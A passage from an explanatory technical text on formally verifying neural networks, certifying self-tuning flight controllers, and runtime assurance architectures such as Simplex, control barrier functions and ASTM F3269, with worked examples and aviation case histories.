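The quickest method is to propagate intervals. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the calculation ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x and cannot both reach 1 at once.

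The verifier can instead split the problem into cases. Each neuron is either active and passes its input through, or inactive and outputs zero. If x is positive, only the first neuron is active and y = x. If x is negative, only the second is active and y = −x. If x is zero, y = 0. So y is at most 1 in every case, which proves the claim. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.8, the first case would have included a counterexample, x = 0.9.

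A third method replaces the intervals with straight lines. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels out, so the proof needs no cases. This is rare in larger networks. Today's best verifiers propagate linear bounds of this kind and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, many combinations are impossible, and tighter bounds on a neuron's input often determine its state, so the verifier doesn't have to check both.

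### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had stored its advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network took five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scored five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, about ten times as many neurons as earlier methods could handle.

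Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still give wrong advice for inputs between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead checked ten properties over continuous ranges of inputs. Two required that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks to which they applied. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four.

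One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored option for a distant, slower aircraft. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was therefore in the requirement, which is a matter for validation. Another counterexample revealed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to correct the network by retraining it.

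Although 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ cases in theory, the solver needed far fewer. For each property it settled, the deepest nesting of splits averaged 69 or less across the networks. Because the solver used rounded arithmetic for speed, its results were not strictly guaranteed. The properties concerned only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision.

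### What verifiers can handle in 2026

These networks are now easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. In the table below, "solved" means that the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

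| Task | Parameters in each network | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety of learned control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 95% |
| Classifying images in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Classifying images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

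The image-classification rates understate the tools' abilities, because the benchmark's makers removed images that a basic method could already verify. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The control problems partly fill the gap that Katz and colleagues left. Each combines a controller, a model of how the system moves and a learned "safety certificate" into one network. The certificate marks out a set of states, and the verifier checks that every state in the set is safe and that the system can never leave the set. If the model of motion is accurate, a successful check covers all the system's future motion within a bounded region. These systems have only two to six state variables.

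Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its calculations. A certifier should therefore want more evidence than a verifier's answer alone. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

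### What the proof covers

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, includes formal methods among the evidence that aviation regulators could use. It concentrates on learned networks, which stay fixed in service. This matters because further training would mean repeating the proof, as with the fuel-measuring network.

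A proof also covers only the stated inputs. An engineer can translate an operating domain for ACAS Xu directly into ranges of distance, angle and speed, but no range of a camera's pixel values corresponds to "dry roads in daylight". Verifiers of image networks therefore usually prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image close to a particular example.

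Even this guarantee requires giving up some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to be verifiable, which sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66 per cent, a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. A similar network built to tolerate changes of up to 8 classified 57 per cent of images correctly, and 35 per cent were proven to stay correct under those changes. Each proof covers only one photograph and its near copies, so it gives no guarantee for new photographs.

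### No formula for a pedestrian

The deeper difficulty with perception is specifying the property to prove. To prove that a network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one in the image, engineers would need to express "there is a pedestrian in the image" as a formula over pixels. Nobody can do this, and if someone could, engineers could detect pedestrians with the formula instead of the network. Local robustness avoids the problem by relying on a person to label each example, but it covers only images close to those examples, which may not include a pedestrian in an unfamiliar pose or coat.

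One way to avoid this problem is to describe changes in the world and calculate their effect on the pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to work out how each pixel can vary as a camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems and proved that the network still recognised the object in 93 of them. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so a robot that rolls forward by a centimetre moves a thousand times as far.

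Another approach joins the perception network to an image generator. In one competition benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a car at that distance. The perception network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can treat the two as a single network with five inputs and check that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The generator thus gives "there is a car 20 metres ahead" a mathematical form. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The weakness of this approach is that a proof covers only the pictures the generator can produce. If the generator never draws a car in fog, the proof does not cover fog, and if it draws cars badly, the proof may concern images that no camera would record.

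A related benchmark uses a generator to learn a realistic distortion, slanted handwriting. Six tools solved all 72 problems and proved correct recognition in 64. Engineers applied the same idea to language in the safeNLP benchmark. They collected rewordings of a sentence, used a language model to convert each into a list of numbers, and found the smallest box containing all the results. The verifier then checked a small classifier on every point in the box. Some of those points may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

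Engineers can also assume that perception meets a stated condition and leave it out of the proof. For example, they might prove that the drone never releases a parcel above a person, provided that the detector reports anyone below within half a second. The proof then needs no formula over pixels, and the planner and release mechanism are simple enough to check. Engineers still have to measure how often the detector meets that condition in real gardens.

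## Proving flight controllers that retune themselves

The proofs described so far cover software that does not change after verification. A flight controller that adjusts its own gains needs a proof that holds while the gains are changing.

### Gains chosen on the ground and gains computed in flight

An aircraft's control surfaces have more effect at high speed than at low speed, so no single gain suits a whole flight. Engineers usually solve this with gain scheduling. They work out a set of gains for each of many combinations of speed, altitude and configuration, and the flight computer selects the set that matches the current conditions. As with the drone that switches between tested rotor schemes, engineers can check each set by simulation and flight test (Jacklin, 2008, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*). The work is laborious because, according to Rushby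 in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, an aircraft often has as many as 30 gain schedules, and each needs certification, as does the blending between them.

A truly adaptive controller computes its gains in flight from the difference between the intended response and the actual one. Its main attraction is that it could handle damage to the aircraft. A gain schedule would need an entry for every way a wing or rudder might fail, and Jacklin points out that this list is infinite. He also warns that software able to rescue a damaged aircraft by changing its controls can make a healthy one unflyable if it malfunctions.

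Researchers have worked on adaptive control for about seven decades, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). Wilkinson and colleagues report that it has reached production in at least one weapon, the JDAM guided bomb. In civil aviation, Jacklin found in 2008 that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight controls beyond gain scheduling. Nguyen (2018) still found none certified for commercial airspace in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*. More recently, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes AI in general as already changing the industry but not yet flying the airplane.

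The obstacle is not a lack of stability proofs. The simplest one takes a few lines.

### A proof for a single gain

Let x be an aircraft's roll rate and u the control input, and suppose that

x′ = ax + u,

where x′ is the rate of change of x and a is a constant that nobody knows. If a is positive, any small roll grows by itself. The designers describe the response they want with a reference model,

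xₘ′ = −xₘ + r,

where r is the pilot's command. The controller applies u = −kx + r. If the designers knew a, they could set k = a + 1, and the aircraft would follow the model exactly. Instead the controller starts from a guess and updates it by the rule

k′ = g·e·x,

where e = x − xₘ is the error and the positive number g sets the speed of adaptation.

Let d = k − (a + 1) be the distance of the gain from its ideal value. Substituting into the equations gives x′ = −x − dx + r, and subtracting the reference model gives e′ = −e − dx. Now define

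V = e²/2 + d²/(2g).

This is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that plays the part of energy: it is zero when the error and the gain are both right, and positive otherwise. Because a is constant, d changes at the same rate as k, so

V′ = e·e′ + d·d′/g = −e² − dex + dex = −e².

The update rule is chosen so that the terms containing the unknown d cancel. Since V never increases, the error e can never exceed √(e₀² + d₀²/g), and d can never exceed √(d₀² + g·e₀²), where e₀ and d₀ are the starting values. The total of e² over all time is also finite. If the pilot's commands stay within limits, e cannot change arbitrarily fast, so the finite total means that e must approach zero.

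This handles the infinitely many gains that defeat ordinary testing, and the engineer never has to learn a.

### What the proof leaves open

Suppose a = 2, the gain starts at 0, the pilot commands no roll, and a gust gives the aircraft a roll rate of 1 while the model's is 0. Then (k − 2)² + g·x² stays constant, which makes the outcome easy to calculate. The last column of the table assumes a delay between measuring x and applying the correction, with the gain held at its final value.

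| Speed of adaptation, g | Largest roll rate | Final gain (ideal: 3) | Delay that makes the final gain unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 4.24 | 0.29 s |
| 100 | 1.02 | 12.2 | 0.12 s |

With slow adaptation, the roll rate more than doubles before it shrinks. The proven upper bound is 3.16, and an engineer can calculate it only with a known range for a. Fast adaptation almost removes the overshoot but leaves the gain four times too high. The ideal gain would tolerate a delay of 0.38 seconds, whereas a much shorter delay will destabilise the controller at this higher gain. Nguyen describes the same trade-off for aircraft, where faster adaptation reduces the delay the system can tolerate.

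In both rows the error goes to zero while the gain settles at the wrong value, because once the aircraft stops rolling the controller has nothing left to learn from. Engineers can add a small test signal to keep the aircraft rolling, a technique called persistent excitation, but Jacklin notes that this degrades steady flight.

Jacklin also objects that a Lyapunov proof cannot guarantee how fast the system recovers. The proof does limit the total time the error can spend above any threshold, because the total of e² over time is finite. For a threshold of 0.1 and g = 1, the limit is 500 seconds, but those seconds can come at any time, so the proof sets no deadline for recovery.

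Sensor noise causes a slower problem. While the pilot commands no roll, the update rule becomes k′ = g·x², which is never negative, so false readings can only raise the gain. With g = 1, rapid noise of about 0.1 raises k by roughly 36 in an hour, far beyond the limit set by a short delay. Nguyen calls this parameter drift, in which a bounded disturbance can produce an unbounded gain while the aircraft still appears to be flying well.

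The equation x′ = ax + u also assumes unlimited control power. In the first row of the table, the controller calls for a u of about −6. If the rudder or ailerons could supply no more than 1, no gain could recover the aircraft from a roll rate above 0.5. Damage can also break the equation by changing the effect of u. If it halves that effect, no value of k makes the aircraft follow the model. If damage changes only a, V jumps to a new value and the same argument starts again, so Jacklin's claim that nothing can be said about stability once damage changes the aircraft's dynamics is too strong in that case.

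### The Rohrs counterexample

In 1985 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that ignoring a minor part of the plant (the thing under control) can invalidate such a proof. Their controller assumed a plant with the equation x′ = −x + 2u, and had to make it respond like a model three times as fast. A feedback gain of 1 achieves this. The simulated plant also contained a second part, whose own motion died away about 15 times faster than the main response. Engineers routinely ignore such parts, and with a fixed gain they could have done so safely, because the complete loop stays stable up to a gain of about 17.

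The researchers then gave the adaptive controller a command that included a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. At that frequency the neglected part makes the plant's response lag half a cycle behind its input, and no choice of gains can match the reference model. The controller kept raising its gains until the loop became unstable. A constant command with a small sinusoidal disturbance could also make the gains drift, leading to instability after a long quiet period. The proof was correct for a plant without the neglected part.

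One remedy is projection, which stops the update whenever it would push a gain outside a fixed range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps every signal bounded for a stated class of neglected dynamics, calculates the range required, and demonstrates the result on the Rohrs example. The engineer no longer has to model these dynamics exactly, but must still show that they belong to the class.

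The proof has to cover a moving gain, because a system can be stable at each fixed setting in a range and become unstable when the setting moves within it. The fact that every fixed gain up to 17 is stable is therefore not enough to justify a cap of, say, 16. Projection also makes the aircraft follow commands less closely, which Nguyen describes as a basic design trade-off.

### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

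The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from dense air to altitudes where the air was so thin that its control surfaces had almost no effect. The third of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller that worked differently from the one in the proof. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. It did this without measuring airspeed or altitude.

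Over 65 flights, at altitudes up to about 108 kilometres, the system gave the pilot a nearly constant response under almost all aerodynamic conditions, without accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. It compensated for failed electronic components so well that pilots generally did not notice the failures. But pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at bad moments. The gain could also rise past the critical value, and slack in the mechanism and saturation in the electronics then made the aircraft's motions diverge.

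On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, an experiment in the wingtip pod began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Malfunction lights came on, the aircraft drifted in yaw, and Adams switched to manual control of the small steering rockets while his main instrument was in a rarely used display mode. Ground controllers kept telling him he was in good shape. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive at 10:34:30. Seven seconds later the MH-96 adaptive flight controller entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54.

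Rushby attributes this crash to adaptive control, which simplifies the history. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing precipitated the accident and that the flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted it. The adaptive controller produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft after it had left its spin, but it did not start the emergency. Engineers knew that the controller tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he took manual control, and Barshi and colleagues think this would probably have prevented the oscillation. A safety argument for the MH-96 therefore depended on a pilot remembering one step under extreme workload.

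In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the failure in a simulation of the aircraft and its original controller, then used later stability theory to design a replacement. They call the new design provably correct. The proof answers the objection that nobody had established the controller's stability, but like the scalar proof, it depends on a model of the aircraft. On the day of the failure, the arcing was also corrupting the aircraft's electrical system.

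### A neural network in an F-15, and L1 control

In NASA's F-15 tests of the 2000s, the controller adapted through a neural network. It used a model of the aircraft to calculate the control-surface deflections that should produce the desired motion, and the network learned to correct for differences between the model and the aircraft. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the test aircraft, a heavily modified NF-15B with additional control surfaces called canards and a single, non-redundant research processor for the network. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* sets out the aims of the second phase, which included adapting to simulated failures and suppressing the sudden motions that accompany them. In 2006 the network learned during flights with injected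 failures.

The tests showed that a network could retune a crewed jet in real time, but they also exposed a hazard that the scalar proof does not cover. Nguyen reports that the programme encountered pilot-induced oscillations, in which a pilot's corrections arrive late and add to the motion they are meant to stop. The proof guarantees that x stays within limits only if the command r does too. When a pilot is reacting to the aircraft's motion, r depends on x, so one would also have to prove that r stays within limits, which would require a model of the pilot.

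L1 adaptive control, a later design, addresses the conflict between fast adaptation and tolerance of delay. The controller estimates the disturbance quickly but filters the estimate before it reaches the control surfaces, so only the slower part of the correction gets through. Engineers can then choose the adaptation speed and the filter bandwidth separately. NASA flew L1 controllers on AirSTAR, an unmanned scale model of an airliner. *L1 Adaptive Controller* (2019) lists flight tests with offset landings, as well as designs for a helicopter and the X-48B aircraft.

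In NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, an aircraft builds its own aerodynamic model as it flies. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes one flight in which engineers used the flaps to remove the aircraft's natural roll stability. They aimed for a roll that would double every half second but achieved only neutral stability. The learning system, running an adaptive controller based on its own model, oscillated in roll at first and then navigated as expected on both attempts. A human pilot flying by remote control also kept the aircraft in the air, with large oscillations the first time, but found it difficult to fly. The paper adds L1 control to compensate for errors in the model while learning continues. These flights tested small unmanned aircraft under a few chosen faults, and they are far from demonstrating the rate of one failure in a billion hours that regulators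 expect for catastrophic conditions.

### What the certification studies found

Jacklin reviewed 25 kinds of evidence called for by DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and judged six harder to provide for adaptive software. These were the performance requirements, the detailed software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the development records and the overall certification plan. Much of the difficulty begins with the requirements. Engineers can specify how much a fixed controller's gain may rise, or how much its response may lag, before the aircraft becomes unstable, but an adaptive controller has no constant gain from which to measure such a margin.

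Redundancy is another gap. Critical systems often run two differently designed programs and compare their outputs, but the outputs of two adaptive controllers may differ before they reach the same end state.

In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) argue that the basic conflict between adaptive systems and certification comes from the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. They group adaptive and intelligent algorithms by approach and identify the certification gaps for each.

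In the most detailed study, Wilkinson and colleagues examined how the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C would apply to an example controller that learns continuously but uses the new settings only after a trigger, such as a detected failure. They recorded which objectives would be difficult to meet, why, and what might help, but did not mark any as passed or failed.

| Difficult objective | Reason | Proposal |
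|---|---|---|
| Turn system requirements into detailed requirements and code | Stability may be lost along the way | Use the mathematical model as the software requirement and prove that each step preserves stability |
| Show that the code does everything intended and nothing else | Reviewers cannot foresee all learned behaviour | Model checking, static analysis and other formal methods |
| Test normal and abnormal cases | Testers cannot cover all learned settings or predict the right outputs | Derive cases and expected results from formal analysis; add randomised simulation |
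| Show that the tests exercise the whole program | Covering the code does not cover the learned settings | Prove properties of every path; develop a new measure of coverage |
| Establish the worst-case use of time and memory | Learning may change it | Set limits and monitor them in flight |

The update rule k′ = g·e·x illustrates the fourth row. In code it is one line with no branches, so a single test executes all of it, whether k is 3 or 300. Wilkinson and colleagues found that other objectives, such as producing the executable program, were no harder than usual, and thought explaining discrepancies in test results was probably no harder either. They lacked the resources to finish the table.

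Their main proposal is to establish safety for the whole system before anyone writes software. Engineers would prove stability and convergence during development, check in flight that the assumptions still hold, and permit adaptive control only when appropriate. The system would fade new settings in gradually and stop learning when the signals are mostly noise, which addresses the drift described above. Wilkinson and colleagues believed that this would fit within existing regulations. However, it requires a way to divide the learned settings into a manageable number of equivalent groups and a way to measure how many of those groups the evidence covers, neither of which existed.

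### Proof, simulation or less adaptation

Researchers disagree about which evidence should count most. Wilkinson and colleagues want to rely more on mathematical analysis and less on testing. Jacklin thinks it quite possible that Lyapunov analysis will never give certifiers enough assurance, partly because few engineers outside the field can follow the proofs, and he expects detailed simulation to provide more of the evidence. But testing every combination of ten uncertain quantities with five values each requires almost ten million runs. NASA's RASCLE tool reduces the number of runs by searching in the direction where stability falls fastest. It can find a dangerous combination sooner, but, as Nguyen says of simulation in general, it cannot prove that none remains. Analysis seems the better foundation for assessing the gain itself, with simulation used to test the assumptions about delays,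 actuators and pilots.

Rushby also objects that adaptive controllers are not deterministic implementations of a fixed algorithm. Wilkinson and colleagues have the better argument here, because their example always gives the same output from the same inputs and learned settings. More fundamentally, Rushby doubts the main reason for wanting adaptation, which is to handle damage. Any certificate for damaged aircraft must state what damage it covers, and he considers it almost impossible to do this usefully, since a surface may, for example, come off cleanly or stay attached and flap. He concludes that engineers may as well certify the controller for the undamaged aircraft and offer only weaker evidence, from simulation, for damaged ones.

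If certifiers still need a proof, he suggests assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the fixed part of the controller must keep the aircraft stable and the adaptation must stay small. He finds adaptive control more attractive for the modest job of trimming the aircraft efficiently and reducing the number of gain schedules, within limits that a simpler certified controller enforces.

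## Backup controllers and runtime monitors

Rushby prefers adaptive control to operate within limits that a simpler certified controller enforces. This approach follows the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha designed. In Simplex, an untrusted controller runs the system most of the time. A monitor checks where that controller's commands would lead, and a switch transfers control to a verified backup before the system can exceed a limit on its behaviour. Simplex is the best-known form of runtime assurance, the practice of monitoring an untrusted component during operation and overriding it when necessary.

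Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly, but they cannot verify a faster one. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. A simple check then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could take the fast program's place.

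Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe after the command takes effect. If so, it allows the command, even a poor one. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's control laws. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

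### When to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which currently satisfy every safety constraint, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system in recoverable states indefinitely. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash.

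Consider a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, with a backup that brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so an engineer might tell the monitor to brake when the gap reaches 40 metres. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the untrusted controller might accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In that time the vehicle could

- travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m, and
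- reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 20.3²/10 = 41.209 m to stop.

The total is 43.224 metres, so the monitor must brake if the gap is 43.2 metres or less. For speed v, braking b, worst-case acceleration a and checking interval T, the rule is to brake unless

gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The naive rule causes a collision if the gap is 40.5 metres at a check. The monitor lets the vehicle continue, and 0.1 seconds later it is travelling at 20.3 m/s with less than 38.5 metres left. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 5.2 m/s.

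### Why the untrusted part can change

A short induction proves that the correct rule works. Suppose the vehicle can stop in time at one check. The rule lets the untrusted controller continue only if, even in the worst case, the vehicle will still be able to stop in time at the next check. Otherwise the vehicle brakes, which also leaves it able to stop in time. So the vehicle can stop in time at every later check.

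This argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so engineers can retrain or replace it, and it can even rewrite itself, without affecting the proof. Hobbs and colleagues say that changing the primary controller does not require repeating the verification. This is a large gain for certifiers, who can examine the brakes, the sensor and one inequality, all of which stay the same, instead of a network's weights after every update.

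The proof depends on the acceleration limit of 3 m/s². If an update unlocked a boost mode that accelerated at 6 m/s², the rule would let the vehicle continue at a gap of 43.3 metres, and the vehicle could hit the obstacle at about 3.4 m/s. The limit must therefore come from something the software cannot alter, such as the motor. Sha adds three conditions that engineers must verify: faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the backup or the switching software, the backup always runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault in the stated fault model. A generated routine that took processor time from the flight controller would violate the second condition, unless the backup had reserved time or its own processor.

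The induction also proves only safety. An update might make the vehicle rush at every obstacle and brake hard each time, which would satisfy the bound but make the vehicle useless. Engineers still have to test each update for performance, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

### Finding the recoverable states

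One inequality describes the recoverable states of the braking vehicle, but an aircraft has many more variables. In one of the two approaches that Hobbs and colleagues describe, engineers compute a safe region in advance, for example from a Lyapunov function, and the monitor checks whether the next state lies inside it. This check is fast in service, but the region may be very hard to compute and may leave out many safe states.

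Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre while the system is running, starting from the state that the proposed command would produce. It allows the command if the simulated manoeuvre breaks no constraint and ends in a small region already known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a circling pattern for an aeroplane. This approach copes better with complicated systems and changing surroundings, but a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

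In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use runtime checks so that the backup does not need to be verified. The backup proposes a complete sequence of commands leading to safety, and the monitor checks it. If the backup fails to produce a safe sequence, the system follows the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues applied the method to groups of F-16s under neural-network control and proved that it prevented collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The backup can therefore be a learned component too, but the safety argument then depends mostly on the model used for the checks.

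### Barrier functions and shields

Simplex replaces the untrusted controller completely, so the intervention can be abrupt. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h(x) of the system's state x that is zero or positive throughout a safe region. A filter then changes each command as little as possible while ensuring that

h′ ≥ −αh,

where h′ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

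For the braking vehicle, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance, d − v²/10. If u is the acceleration, then h′ = −v − vu/5, and the condition becomes u ≤ 5αh/v − 5. At 20 m/s with α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Gap | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 m | 3 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

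If the untrusted controller commands gentle acceleration at 50 metres, the filter substitutes braking at 2.5 m/s². It does not intervene if the controller is already braking at 3 m/s². The ride is smoother, but the filter starts intervening at 72 metres instead of 43.2. A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 10, the filter permits full acceleration down to 43.2 metres, almost exactly the Simplex threshold, because the condition then approximates a prediction 0.1 seconds ahead. These figures assume that the filter acts continuously, and one that acts in steps needs an extra margin.

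A shield does a similar job for a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. If the system has finitely many states, engineers can build the shield by marking every state that violates the bound. They then mark every state where all available actions might lead to a marked state, and repeat this step until there are no new states to mark. The shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. For the two warehouse vehicles, it could enforce the repaired rule for entering the narrow aisle.

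Shields are useful during training because a learner otherwise has to try dangerous actions to discover that they are dangerous. However, a learner that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so removing the shield later could be unsafe. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones to demonstrate reinforcement-trained networks for inspecting spacecraft, and kept runtime assurance on to enforce limits on position and velocity.

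### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards body ASTM International turned this architecture into a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance. This may be a neural network, a car part with no aviation paperwork or a human pilot. Four trusted components surround it:

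| Component | Task | For the braking vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Check that data are valid and physically consistent | Reject a gap that jumps by 30 metres in 0.1 seconds |
| Safety monitor | Detect that the system is about to leave the safe state | Apply the 43.2-metre rule |
| Switch | Pass on commands from exactly one source | Connect either the controller or the brakes |
| Recovery function | Keep the system within its bounds | Brake at 5 m/s² |

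The designer must define the bounds that the system may never cross and an earlier threshold that triggers recovery. They must account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and ensure that switching does not cause a harmful jolt. They must also work out the system's coverage, R ∩ M, where R is the set of conditions in which at least one recovery function demonstrably works and M is the set in which at least one monitor demonstrably detects misbehaviour. The designer must ensure that the system operates only within this coverage. For the vehicle, the coverage would exclude icy roads, where the brakes cannot deliver 5 m/s².

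Other items are recommendations. The designer should keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, avoid rapid switching back and forth, and not use runtime assurance to excuse a badly designed complex function. ASTM sets no numerical limits for false alarms or switching. The rigour required of the four components depends on a separate safety assessment of the aircraft.

The 2021 revision allows upgrades to the complex function after initial certification. It aims to minimise the resulting changes to the approval but does not rule them out. One appendix applies the architecture to a neural network that adapts an unmanned aircraft's flight controls, a kind of system that was hard to fit into the older software standards.

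### Ground collision avoidance

The most successful example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects against errors by human pilots. It compares a fighter jet's predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map, and when a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

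The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that development testing included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and says that more than 600 F-16s carry it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives totals of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from flying a controllable F-16 into the ground.

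This is strong evidence that a simple backup can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify. But the backup is a single manoeuvre that every pilot knows, and the hazard is the ground, which is mapped and does not move. A bound involving pedestrians would be harder to establish because pedestrians move.

### Learned agents and filters on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes 21 test flights in which learned agents flew it, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, which illustrates how quickly developers can revise an untrusted controller when something else protects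 the aircraft.

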